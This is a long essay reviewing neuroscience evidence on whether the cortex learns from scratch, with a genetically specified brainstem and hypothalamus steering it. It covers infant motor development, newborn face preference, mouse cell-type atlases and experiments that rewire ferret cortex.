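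The children also do much less than rats without a cortex, which can raise a litter. Most of the children never reach for an object. This may be because humans depend more on learned skills, as Byrnes would expect, but the children also have damage outside the cortex and serious medical problems, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

### When the cortex starts to control movement

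A healthy newborn has a cortex, and electrical recordings show that it is active. Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, argue that this activity does not affect behaviour at first, and that the brainstem produces all of a newborn's movements.

Their main evidence concerns the primary motor cortex. Electrical stimulation of this area makes an adult animal move, but not a very young one. In rats, stimulation first produces simple movements, such as extending the wrist, at about 25 days of age. It can produce a grasp at 30 days, and the movements grow more complex until about day 60. In kittens younger than 60 days, 5% of the tested sites produced a movement, compared with about 67% in kittens aged 81 to 90 days.

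In young rats, neurons in the motor cortex fire after a movement, so they must be registering the movement rather than causing it. Much of this activity comes from the hundreds of thousands of twitches that a rat pup makes each day in its sleep. In *Neural decoding reveals specialized kinematic tuning after an abrupt cortical transition*, Glanz, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2023) report that these neurons abruptly change how they represent limb movements during development, and that their activity carries more information afterward.

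Parts of the brainstem already control movement soon after birth. In one-week-old rats, neurons in a midbrain structure called the red nucleus fire before a forelimb moves, and stimulating them moves the limb. In two-day-old kittens, stimulating the superior colliculus moves the eyes, limbs, neck, whiskers and ears.

Researchers can't put electrodes into a healthy baby's cortex, so the human evidence is less direct. A stroke in the motor cortex often paralyses an adult immediately, but disability from a similar stroke around birth usually can't be detected for at least six months. Blumberg and Adolph estimate that the cortex begins to control movement when a baby is three to six months old.

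Two groups of infant researchers replied. In *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition*, Aslin, Fox and colleagues objected that most of the evidence came from rodents and that none of it directly showed that the human cortex is disconnected from the circuits that move the eyes. They noted that brain recordings from young infants often match what the infants' looking and sucking suggest they can perceive. They also warned that evidence from babies with strokes is hard to interpret, because their brains may have reorganised.

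Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, pointed out that adult thought also depends on constant exchanges between the cortex and the structures beneath it. They proposed that the cortex influences behaviour weakly at first and gradually more strongly during the first year. They acknowledged that both their proposal and the one they were criticising go well beyond the existing data.

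In their reply, *Infant action and cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) added evidence from macaques. They placed rats, cats and macaques on a common scale of 271 events in brain development and found that the motor cortex starts to produce movement at a similar point in all three species. The same point in humans would come no earlier than six months after birth. But they acknowledged that nobody has done the relevant stimulation experiments on eye movements in any species, which is a serious gap because most research on what young infants know depends on where they look.

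Their account of magnetic stimulation is also inconsistent. Their first article says that magnetic pulses over a newborn's motor cortex elicit movements, while their reply says that the pulses activate the arm muscles without moving the arm. In both, they reasonably argue that a working connection doesn't show that the baby uses it, but the inconsistency weakens this part of the human evidence.

Byrnes's model could be right whether or not the cortex affects behaviour at birth. If it has a weak effect from birth, it may be using what it learned in the womb. If it has no effect for months, it could still have innate knowledge that it can't use until its connections mature. Blumberg and Adolph's evidence helps Byrnes mainly by weakening the argument that newborns' abilities show that the cortex has innate knowledge.

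Newborns can tell apart bars tilted at different angles, but this doesn't prove that their visual cortex is working. In the 1980s researchers showed newborns bars tilted at 45 degrees until they lost interest, then bars tilted at 135 degrees, and the babies started looking again. Some psychologists thought this did prove it, because they believed that only the cortex had neurons that respond to particular angles. Researchers later found such neurons in the superior colliculus and even in the retina.

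Newborns also have knowledge acquired before birth. They prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's, which they show by changing how they suck. In another experiment, French newborns lying on small skateboards moved their limbs more when they heard French than when they heard English. The researchers credited the cortex, but even if they were right, this would not be evidence against learning from scratch, because a preference for French must come from experience. The researchers also did not find a similar effect in babies whose mothers spoke English.

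### Faces and imitation

John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that newborns have an innate mechanism below the cortex that makes them look at faces. In experiments that Johnson and his colleagues published that year, babies less than an hour old turned their eyes and heads further to follow a face-like pattern than one with the same features scrambled. This tendency faded after about a month. Morton and Johnson suggested that the early mechanism ensures that the cortex gets plenty of visual input from faces, from which it gradually learns to tell people apart.

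Like Byrnes's model, this proposal relies on crude innate teaching. Francesca Simion and colleagues found supporting evidence in 1998 by testing newborns with one eye covered. The babies preferred face-like patterns only when the patterns appeared on the outer side of the uncovered eye's view, which has stronger connections to the superior colliculus than the inner side.

The innate mechanism may be less specific than a face detector. In 2004 Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues reported that newborns look longer at patterns with more features in the upper half, even when the patterns don't resemble a face. This preference might be enough to draw newborns' attention to faces, since faces are the most common top-heavy things they see up close.

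The cortex may also play a part in newborns' responses to faces. Aslin and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Marco Buiatti and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity from newborns' scalps and found a response to face-like patterns that appeared to come from the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph accept that a newborn's cortex responds to what the baby sees, but think it may just be receiving signals from the deeper structures that direct the baby's gaze. Scalp recordings alone can't show which of them is right, and neither can brain scans that show areas responding to faces in older infants.

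The evidence for newborn imitation is much weaker. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. To do that, a baby would have to match what it saw to movements of its own face, which it had never seen. The claim became famous, and Byrnes notes that two respected books on child development repeated it as settled fact.

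Other laboratories have often failed to reproduce the result. In the most thorough test, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) showed each of 106 babies eleven gestures or other displays at one, three, six and nine weeks of age, and found no reliable evidence that the babies imitated any of them. The babies stuck out their tongues when an adult did, but they did so just as often in response to other displays. Meltzoff and his colleagues criticised the methods and argued that the data did contain evidence of tongue imitation.

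Babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, so the gesture may be a general reaction to anything interesting. Blumberg and Adolph add that tongue protrusion is most frequent at birth, even when there is nothing to copy, and becomes rarer over the next three months. Newborn imitation is therefore too doubtful to count against Byrnes's model.

### Expanding shadows, and chicks hatched in the dark

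The mouse's escape from an overhead shadow is a better test, because researchers have identified much of the circuit. In 2013 Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister showed that laboratory mice that had never met a hawk run for shelter or freeze when a dark disc expands above them. In 2018 Dominic Evans, Tiago Branco and colleagues traced how mice decide to flee. Neurons in the superior colliculus become more active as the threat increases. They connect to neurons in the periaqueductal grey, a neighbouring part of the midbrain, which start the escape. These connections are weak, so the mouse runs only when the threat signal is strong enough.

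The cortex can influence this circuit. In 2014 Xinyu Zhao, Mingna Liu and Jianhua Cang silenced the visual cortex of mice and found that neurons in the superior colliculus responded less strongly to expanding discs. But the neurons still responded most to the same kinds of expanding discs, so the cortex seems to adjust the strength of the response without determining what triggers it. This is very good evidence that the brainstem can detect a threat and start an escape, though the visual experience of these adult mice may have helped to tune the circuit.

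Researchers can hatch chicks in the dark and test them before they have any visual experience, because chicks can walk soon after hatching. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato showed such chicks moving points of light, the first things they had ever seen. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like the joints of a walking hen rather than points that moved non-biologically. Points that moved like a walking cat worked as well, so the chicks' innate preference was for the way animals move, not for their own species.

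Chicks also learn to follow whatever moving object they see soon after hatching, which is called imprinting. Gabriel Horn, Johnson and their colleagues found that damage to a small region of the chick's pallium prevented imprinting but left intact an unlearned preference for objects that look like a hen. This result helped inspire Morton and Johnson's theory of how babies learn faces. The finding also fits Byrnes's division well, since the learned preference depends on a region of the pallium that the innate one does not need. But the damage covered only a small part of the pallium, so the innate preference might depend on another part.

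In 2017 Uwe Mayer and colleagues reported that when chicks with no visual experience first saw another live chick, cells became active in the septum and in the bird's equivalent of the amygdala. Byrnes puts much of the amygdala and part of the septum in the learning subsystem. These areas may help drive the chick's approach, or their activity may only reflect signals from the brainstem, as Blumberg and Adolph suggest for the newborn cortex. To find out, researchers could silence these areas before a chick first sees light and test whether it still approaches.

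## Is the cortex built the same way throughout, with the genetic detail packed below it?

Experiments on newborns cannot show what the cortex contains before it learns, so supporters of the model also argue from the brain's structure. They claim that the cortex repeats much the same circuit everywhere, so its areas would have to learn their different jobs. They also claim that the special-purpose circuits specified by the genome are mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, citing recent counts of cell types as evidence.

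### One circuit, many skills

In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle pushed electrodes down through the cortex of cats and found that neurons stacked above one another respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. In a 1978 essay he proposed that the whole neocortex consists of such columns, the narrowest containing about a hundred neurons, and that all of them process their inputs in basically the same way. In his view, an area handles vision or movement because of what it connects to.

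Byrnes holds a modern version of this idea, cortical uniformity. He expects that a researcher who understood one area of neocortex in working detail would be well on the way to understanding the rest. An adult's neocortex handles sight, sound, movement, language and planning. If every area runs roughly the same algorithm, something else must make them differ, and that could be learning. Engineers have trained networks of one design, the transformer, to write prose, produce images and music, and control robots. Byrnes says he can't see how uniformity could be true if the cortex did not learn from scratch.

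A cortex that evolution had already trained could look just as uniform under a microscope as one that learns from scratch. Two networks of the same design can do different jobs because the strengths of their connections differ, and the design doesn't show whether learning or the genome set those strengths. To exclude a pre-trained cortex, Byrnes needs a further premise, that the genome is too small to specify many individual connections. The premise is reasonable, but the genome could still set up coarse patterns. Uniformity therefore makes learning more likely but doesn't require it. Experiments that change an area's inputs, such as the rewiring of ferrets' brains, test the idea more directly than anatomy can.

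### How uniform the cortex is

The cortex visibly varies from area to area. Most of it has three to six layers, but the visual cortex of primates has more. Areas also differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their neurons and their connections to the rest of the brain. Byrnes himself cites a 2016 map by Glasser and colleagues that distinguishes 180 areas.

He treats these differences as variations in the settings, wiring plan and teaching signals of one algorithm, but almost any difference could be called a setting. His best answer is that the three-layered cortex changes gradually into the six-layered kind, with intermediate zones between them. Two versions of one learning algorithm could blend like this, since an engineer can shrink part of a network step by step and it will still work at every stage, whereas a program halfway between two unrelated algorithms would do nothing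 useful.

This is suggestive, but a gradual change in structure can accompany a real change in function. Human teeth grade from incisors that cut to molars that grind, though all are made of the same materials. For the argument to work, researchers would have to show that the intermediate zones compute something intermediate.

In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued against the idea that the cortex repeats a single circuit. They suggested that it has a varied set of basic operations, such as holding an item in memory, routing a signal or handling a sequence, and that different areas combine them differently. They compared it to a type of computer chip whose blocks engineers can reconnect for each job. If they are right, the cortex is not uniform, but it could still learn from scratch, because experience might determine how the operations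 are combined. Marblestone now puts more weight on uniformity. In *Asterisk*, he describes the neocortex's structure as relatively simple and consistent, though he adds that its capacity for complex thought comes partly from architecture that exists before learning.

Byrnes makes similar proposals for the other parts of the learning subsystem. Medium spiny neurons seem to occur throughout the striatum, which he defines broadly. He suspects that the whole structure runs one learning algorithm, and he thinks he may have been the first to write the phrase "striatal uniformity". The equivalent idea for the cerebellum, the "universal cerebellar transform", is older, but researchers have not agreed on it.

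### Counting cell types

Neuroscientists now sort neurons by which genes are active in them. They break up a piece of brain, read the RNA in each cell or cell nucleus, and use a computer to group cells with similar readings. Each group is called a cluster, which may or may not be a true cell type. A second method reads RNA in thin, intact slices of brain, which shows where the cells in each cluster are.

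Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, applied these methods to the whole mouse brain. They profiled about 7 million cells from 317 mice, kept the 4 million with the cleanest readings, and sorted them into 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 were neuronal. They grouped the clusters into larger families called subclasses and located the clusters in brain slices containing another 4.3 million cells.

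| Group of neurons in the mouse | Clusters | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and rest of the pallium | 517 | 38 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the pallium, striatum and pallidum | 1,051 | 52 |
| Neurons of the hypothalamus and nearby parts of the amygdala and pallidum | 1,404 | 73 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 148 | 10 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 | 84 |
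| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 | 75 |

The second and third rows overlap, so the columns add up to slightly more than the true totals. The last two rows contain nearly half of all the neuronal clusters. The mouse's pallium is 4 to 15 times larger than any other major division of its brain, and Yao and colleagues sampled far more cells from it, yet it has only a moderate number of clusters.

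Two other mouse atlases appeared at about the same time. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) sampled almost 4.4 million nuclei from 92 places and kept splitting them into groups until no further split was supported by at least three distinguishing genes. They found 4,998 clusters, with the greatest diversity in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and the hindbrain (pons and medulla). *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* reports more than 5,000 clusters, but it shares data with the atlas of Yao and colleagues, so it isn't an independent count.

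Human brains show the same broad pattern. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues (2023) examined more than three million nuclei from about 100 pieces of tissue taken from three people after death. They found 461 clusters, divided into 3,313 subclusters, with high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain (Allen Institute, *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*). According to Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023), the brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex, which surprised Siletti.

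In the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues, the nearest molecular relatives of the cortex's inhibitory neurons are spread across the striatum, the pallidum and even the hypothalamus. The excitatory neurons, which carry signals out of an area, have close relatives only in other parts of the cortex, including the hippocampus and olfactory cortex. This supports Byrnes's decision to treat the whole pallium as one family. But Siletti and colleagues found some neurons that are specific to particular areas of human cortex, so the areas are not exact copies of one another.

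### Chen and Macosko's explanation

In their February 2026 preprint, Chen and Macosko, who had both worked on the atlas of Langlieb and colleagues, use the two subsystems to explain the pattern. They argue that a learning circuit needs many copies of a few cell types, because what it stores depends on its inputs and training, while a hardwired circuit needs its own parts. Swallowing, for instance, requires a circuit in the medulla that contracts dozens of muscles in order while tracking breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. The steering subsystem has to contain hundreds of such routines, each with different inputs, outputs and timing.

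They express this as a pair of scaling laws of the form

T = cNᵏ

where T is the number of cell types, N is the number of neurons, and c and k are constants. For the learning subsystem they propose an exponent k below 1. If k were 0.25, ten thousand times as many neurons would bring only ten times as many types. For the steering subsystem they propose an exponent above 1. If k were 1.5, four times as many neurons would bring eight times as many types. (These values are invented for illustration.) This would explain how the human cortex doubled in size within about six million years of our separation from chimpanzees, since evolution had only to make more copies of an existing design.

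The evidence for the laws is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Chen and Macosko compare different regions of the mouse brain, which they had already sorted into learning and steering, but a law about how brains grow needs counts from the same region in brains of many sizes. They state that learning structures have kept similar numbers of cell types over evolutionary time. To support the laws, they would also need to show that the number of types in the hypothalamus rises faster than its number of neurons from small species to large ones.

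The explanation also came after the data, although Byrnes had published his model before the whole-brain atlases appeared. We would expect a steering subsystem full of special-purpose circuits to have many cell types. But researchers already had hints that the hypothalamus was unusually complex, and other interpretations fit the same counts.

### Does a variety of cells mean hardwired function?

The number of cell types depends heavily on how researchers count. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* reviews successive studies of one family of inhibitory cells in the cortex. An early study found three types and a later one found six, and the number often doubled or tripled from one study to the next as researchers sequenced more cells. Taken literally, the atlases would also mean that a mouse has more kinds of neuron than a person. The count also depends on how thoroughly researchers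 sample each region. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covers the neocortex thoroughly but only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem, so its totals cannot be used to compare the number of types in these regions.

These problems probably don't explain the main pattern. Yao and colleagues found that the number of clusters in a region did not depend on how many cells they had sampled there. When they tested how reliably a computer could return cells to their original groups, the typical accuracy was 87% for clusters and 98% for subclasses. Counting the more reliable subclasses gives much the same picture, with the midbrain and hindbrain, together with the cerebellum's inhibitory cells, accounting for about half of the neuronal subclasses.

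The meaning of these clusters is less clear. Clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ from one another by fewer genes than clusters in the cortex do. Yao and colleagues describe the upper part of the brain as having fewer but highly distinct types, and the lower part as having many closely related ones. They warn that some clusters may not be true types, and that cells from the midbrain and hindbrain were especially hard to extract intact. The human data pose a similar problem. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* describes a group from the human atlas called "splatter neurons", which vary more among themselves than the neurons in any other group and are most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain. The boundaries between types are therefore least clear in some of the regions most important to the argument.

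The result also depends on the scale of the comparison. Yao and colleagues found more clusters in a single area of cortex than in many of the small cell groups of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Much of the deep regions' variety comes from their many small groups, each with its own cells. Langlieb and colleagues instead counted the types needed to account for 95% of the cells they could place in each structure, and found the highest averages in the midbrain. By either measure, the deep regions look more like a collection of separate devices than one large repeating circuit, as Chen and Macosko's explanation requires.

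Yao and colleagues suggest a different reason for the pattern, one that doesn't require a division between learning and hardwired circuits. They think the lower part of the brain handles survival functions such as feeding and reproduction, is more ancient, and has been under tighter evolutionary constraint, so its many dedicated cell types have changed little. The upper part expanded and diversified faster. Chen and Macosko instead expect continuing pressure to add new types to the steering subsystem, and they cite evidence that the midbrain has gained some recently. Comparing the hypothalamus across many species could show which explanation is right.

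Some of the variety may also reflect where a cell came from. During development, genes for transcription factors mark out the parts of the embryo, and these genes are among the best predictors of a neuron's cluster in the adult. Two neurons in different parts of the medulla could carry different markers while doing similar work. Langlieb and colleagues leave open which clusters development fixes permanently and which might change with the time of day or an animal's experience.

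Two regions show that cell types do not reliably indicate whether a circuit learns. The thalamus has few cell-type clusters in the atlas of Yao and colleagues, yet Byrnes no longer counts it as part of the learning subsystem. Chen and Macosko list it among the diverse regions, which is hard to reconcile with that atlas. Neurons in the cerebellar nuclei resemble those of the medulla more than those of the cerebellar cortex, although mice can store a learned blink in these nuclei.

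A region with many cell types can learn too. The superior colliculus keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements lined up, and it can realign them when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this takes only about eight adjustable quantities, which would make it a small correction rather than learning from scratch. He says he doesn't know the details, and we can't work them out from a list of the colliculus's cell types.

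Experiments on particular cells are better evidence than counts. Chen and Macosko cite rodent studies in which stimulating specific groups of deep neurons produced thirst, itch or nausea, and one that linked a group to the experience of social isolation. They also cite reports of people who felt despair, shame or sudden generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus, but these cases are few, and an electrode excites whatever fibres pass near it. The rodent experiments show that some deep cell types serve particular drives, as the model predicts, but they cover only a handful of the thousands of types.

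### What a random layer can and cannot do

Byrnes finds another structural argument especially persuasive. Several learning circuits begin with a layer containing a very large number of small neurons, each of which combines a few incoming signals. This layer performs pattern separation, turning similar inputs into patterns of activity that overlap less. If each cell combines a random set of signals, he argues, the rest of the brain cannot use the layer's output until it has learned what each cell responds to.

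Suppose an animal does best to approach smell A or smell B but to ignore the mixture. An output neuron that only adds up signals for A and B cannot do this, because the mixture always gives the larger total. A layer of randomly connected cells can solve the problem if one of them happens to fire only when both smells are present. With connection strengths of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for the mixture cell, the output is 1 for either smell alone and 0 for both together. The mixture cell might be number 17 in one animal and number 402 in another, so the genome cannot set the strength of −2 in advance.

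An engineer would usually train the first layer too. This may be hard for neurons to do, because the error at the output would have to travel back through the circuit and correct the right connections in the earlier layer. Theorists have proposed many ways the brain could do it, but Byrnes doubts that they settle the question. A very wide random layer avoids the problem, because some of its cells will be useful by chance and the brain only has to adjust the connections after it.

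Fruit flies provide the best evidence that such layers exist. The fly's mushroom body has about 2,000 main neurons, called Kenyon cells, on each side, and receives smell signals through some fifty channels. Sophie Caron and colleagues (2013) traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found no pattern in which channels met on the same cell. Each cell samples about seven channels, and there are roughly 100 million ways to choose seven from fifty, so a given combination will rarely occur in two flies.

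Toshihide Hige and colleagues (2015) recorded from the mushroom body's output neurons, which researchers can identify individually in every fly. The same neuron responded to smells very differently in different flies, but almost identically on the two sides of one fly's brain. The differences between flies depended on a gene needed for normal learning. This is what one would expect if the two sides of a fly's brain had different random wiring but had learned from the same experiences.

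But the wiring is not completely random. Zhihao Zheng and colleagues (2022) mapped it with an electron microscope and found that channels responding mainly to food smells connected to the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance, apparently because their fibres end close together. Byrnes accepts such large-scale order and claims only that the wiring is random locally, within a small cluster of cells.

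That concession weakens his argument. If food channels tend to meet in one part of the layer, the genome could connect an output neuron to that part, and the neuron would favour food smells before any learning. A neuron could also measure how strong a smell was by adding up the activity of the whole layer. Local randomness rules out only innate content that depends on the exact role of each neighbouring cell.

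The argument is less secure in mammals, and Byrnes says he is unsure whether the wiring is random in vertebrates. He finds it hard to imagine how the genome could dictate the connections of so many granule cells in the cerebellum. But Tri Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reconstructed part of a mouse's cerebellum from electron microscope images and found that granule cells shared inputs more than random wiring would predict. Their simulations suggested that the overlap protects signals from noise while only slightly reducing the circuit's capacity. The finding contradicts the simplest random models, but it doesn't show that the genome chose the individual connections, since growth and experience might have produced the overlap.

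The hippocampus has its own granule cells, in a part called the dentate gyrus. The atlas of Yao and colleagues confirms that new ones continue to form in adult mice. Cells that join a working circuit so late seem less likely to follow a precise inherited wiring plan, but their late arrival is not evidence that they connect at random.

Byrnes's case is weakest for the neocortex, where he points to small cells in layer 4, a main input layer in many areas. In *Scaling Principles of Distributed Circuits*, Srinivasan and Stevens (2019) contrast the wiring of the visual system with that of olfactory circuits. Neurons from the retina reach predictable places in the visual cortex, so the cortex receives an orderly map of what the eye sees. In olfactory circuits, the targets are unpredictable and spread throughout the circuit. The fly's mushroom body is wired more like the olfactory circuits, so a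 result from it may not apply to visual cortex. Layer 4 cells could still connect at random to neighbouring fibres within the map, but the map gives the genome some control over what each patch of cortex receives.

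## Does rewired cortex show that any patch can learn any job?

The genome strongly influences which inputs each patch of cortex receives. Researchers have changed those inputs early in life in rats, hamsters and ferrets to see what the patch becomes, and blindness and deafness change them in a similar way in people. The animal experiments began with the question of how the cortex comes to have separate areas, which is narrower than whether any patch can learn any job. Even so, people who believe in a general-purpose cortex often treat the results as decisive.

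### Areas drawn by genes or by inputs

In 1988 Pasko Rakic proposed that the embryo contains a "protomap" of the cortex. Cortical neurons descend from dividing cells deep in the embryonic brain, and he suggested that these cells already differ according to the area their descendants will form. When he removed both eyes from monkey fetuses, the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes, ended up much smaller than normal but kept its typical layers. In 1989 Dennis O'Leary proposed instead that the cortex begins as a "protocortex" that is much the same everywhere, and that fibres arriving from the thalamus turn one part into visual cortex and another into auditory cortex.

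Byrnes's model is compatible with either theory, because it allows the genome to supply a wiring plan and local settings, and a protomap might consist only of these. But the protocortex fits the model better, because a patch that could still become either visual or auditory is unlikely to contain ready-made circuits for seeing.

O'Leary tested his idea with transplants. In a rat's touch cortex, each whisker has its own cluster of cells, called a barrel, and the barrels are arranged in the same pattern as the whiskers. In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and O'Leary took visual cortex from rat embryos late in pregnancy and put it where the barrels would form in newborn rats. Fibres from the touch part of the thalamus grew into the transplants, and barrels formed there, which never happens in visual cortex left in its usual place. O'Leary and Brent Stanfield had already found that a transplant's outputs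 also depend on its new location. Young neurons in visual cortex send fibres to the spinal cord but soon lose them. When the researchers moved such neurons to the region that controls movement, the neurons kept the fibres.

This evidence was anatomical, so it doesn't show that the rats could use the transplants to feel. The barrel pattern also came from the whiskers through the thalamus, and the transplanted tissue only had to respond to it.

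Other experiments favoured Rakic. In 1994 Michel Cohen-Tannoudji, Charles Babinet and Marion Wassef moved pieces of cortex between sites in mice that carried a genetic marker of the touch area. Whether the marker appeared depended on where the tissue had come from. Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove reported in 2001 that adding or blocking FGF8, a signalling protein that the front of the cortex normally releases, shifted the borders between areas in mouse embryos. When they added a second source at the back, some mice grew part of a second set of barrels. Most developmental biologists now combine the two theories. Chemical signals lay out the areas roughly, and the incoming fibres and their activity fill in much of the detail.

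### Sending the eye's signals to auditory cortex

The best-known experiments left the cortex in place and changed the signals that reached it. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, the method goes back to Schneider, who damaged the superior colliculus of newborn hamsters and found that retinal fibres grew into parts of the thalamus that normally get little or no visual input. Frost, in hamsters, and Mriganka Sur, in ferrets, also cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory thalamus, and retinal fibres then took over the vacant space.

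Ferrets suit this surgery because they are born before fibres from the thalamus have grown into the layers of the cortex. After the surgery, the auditory thalamus keeps its usual connections to the auditory cortex but carries signals from the eye. By 1992 Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown that neurons in the rewired auditory cortex respond to light and form a map of visual space.

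Cells in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at particular angles, and neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar angles. Together they form an orderly map with "pinwheels", points where regions that prefer different angles meet. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for such a map in four rewired ferrets. They showed the animals striped patterns and filmed the slight changes in the light that the cortex reflects when it is active. They also injected a tracer that shows which distant cells connect to a given spot.

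| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sharply cells prefer one angle | sharply | equally sharply | no visual response found |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | none |
| Regions preferring one angle | small, regularly spaced | larger, less regular | none |
| Patches of cells connected to one spot | about 12 | about 12 | about 4 |
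| Length of the connected region | 4.8 mm | 4.0 mm | 3.2 mm |

The rewired cortex had developed cells much like those of visual cortex, though their arrangement was cruder. Its internal connections had also changed, even though the surgery did not touch them. In ordinary auditory cortex, these connections run along the strips of cells that respond to the same pitch. In rewired cortex, they ran across what would normally be those strips. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that rewiring also changes the connections between the two hemispheres.

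Rewiring changed only some features of the auditory thalamus. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* reports that the retinal fibres there separated by eye, as they do in the visual thalamus, but that the auditory thalamus kept its usual cell layout. Later work in Sur's laboratory found that cutting the auditory fibres did not alter the genes that distinguish the two parts of the thalamus.

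The auditory cortex may also have been partly prepared for vision. Sharma and colleagues detected no visual response in the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets, but their camera averages over many cells. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that electrodes did detect cells there that respond to light, some of which also respond to sound. Such cells could have helped the auditory cortex begin responding to the new input, but they would not by themselves explain how it developed a map of angles with pinwheels, which it normally lacks.

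### What the rewired ferrets could see

A cell that responds to light might still be useless, or the rest of the brain might treat its signals as sound. In 2000 von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested this in ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere. They trained the animals to go left for a light that reached the normal hemisphere and right for a sound, and then presented a light to the rewired hemisphere. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, an animal that experienced this light as a sound should go right, but the ferrets went left.

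The researchers then destroyed parts of the brain to find out which pathway the animals were using. Damage to the visual thalamus made little difference. Damage to the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced responses to light on that side but left responses to sound intact. Before this damage, the ferrets could also tell apart stripes of different widths, though not stripes as fine as the normal visual pathway can resolve. This limit may come from the retinal input rather than the cortex, because in 1993 Roe and colleagues found evidence that the misdirected fibres come from W cells, retinal cells that give only coarse vision.

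The ferrets may have learned to go left. They had grown up with one rewired hemisphere and had often watched things move from one half of their view to the other, so the rest of the brain had many chances to learn that activity in that piece of auditory cortex meant light.

A rewired pathway also keeps some of its old connections. Mice usually learn to fear a tone faster than a light, but Sur's laboratory found that mice with retinal fibres rerouted to the auditory thalamus learned to fear a light unusually quickly. This is likely because the auditory thalamus connects directly to the amygdala, which gave visual signals a short route there. The surgery changed only the inputs, but the jobs a piece of cortex or thalamus can do also depend on its outputs.

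Izraeli et al. (2002) did the reverse experiment, removing the eyes of newborn hamsters so that sound activated structures that normally serve vision.

### Reading with the visual cortex

Blindness provides a human version of the reversed experiment without surgery. In 1996 Sadato and colleagues reported that blind people use the primary visual cortex when they read Braille. Other laboratories later found responses there to speech, arithmetic and memory tasks. When cortex that normally serves one sense takes on another sense or task, researchers call it cross-modal plasticity.

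Activity in the visual cortex doesn't by itself show that blind people need it to read Braille. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues held a magnetic coil to the back of blind readers' heads. Its pulses briefly disrupt the cortex beneath, and the readers made twice as many errors as when the coil fired into the air. Pulses in the same place did not impair sighted people identifying raised letters by touch. Three years later, Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from early life, who could no longer read Braille after strokes on both sides of the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, although she could still feel normally with her fingers. Her case adds evidence that doesn't depend on the coil, whose effects can spread well beyond the spot beneath it.

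The most surprising evidence involves language. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the occipital cortex of people blind from birth responded more to meaningful words and to sentences with more complex grammar. People with stronger responses also did better on the grammar tasks. Activity during mental arithmetic varied with the difficulty of the problem, and partly different patches responded to language, memory and deliberate control. Marina Bedny concluded in 2017 that areas of human cortex are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, each able to take on a broad range of unrelated functions. If she is right, the visual cortex gets its job from whichever signals dominate it as it grows, and without input from the eyes those signals come from the areas that handle language and planning.

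A more modest interpretation is that each area keeps doing the same kind of work and only its source of information changes. In blind people, an area that normally tracks moving sights responds to moving sounds and touches, and an area that normally responds to pictures of bodies responds to models of hands explored by touch. This interpretation fits perception well, but grammar and arithmetic are not obviously the same kind of work as vision.

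*A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* attributes the unusual visual cortex of blind people mainly to the different skills they have spent years acquiring, rather than to their lack of sight. A blind baby, for example, learns to recognise her father by his footsteps instead of his face. One would expect a learning circuit to be shaped by practice in this way.

### Deaf cats and deaf people

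Researchers can test cats more directly than people, by cooling a small patch of cortex until it stops working and then letting it warm up again. In one study, three cats deaf from birth were better than three hearing cats at locating things far out to the side and at detecting movement. Cooling a part of the deaf cats' auditory cortex that hearing cats use to locate sounds removed their advantage in locating things, and cooling another part removed their advantage in detecting movement. Cooling the same parts in the hearing cats did not affect their vision.

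Another study tested three cats deafened eight days after birth. Cooling a third auditory region almost eliminated their ability to turn towards things on the opposite side, but in hearing cats it disrupted only the response to sounds. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect the deaf cats' vision, and cooling an area of visual cortex stopped both deaf and hearing cats from finding visual targets. So the deaf cats had come to rely on certain parts of their auditory cortex for seeing, but could use them this way only while the visual cortex was also working.

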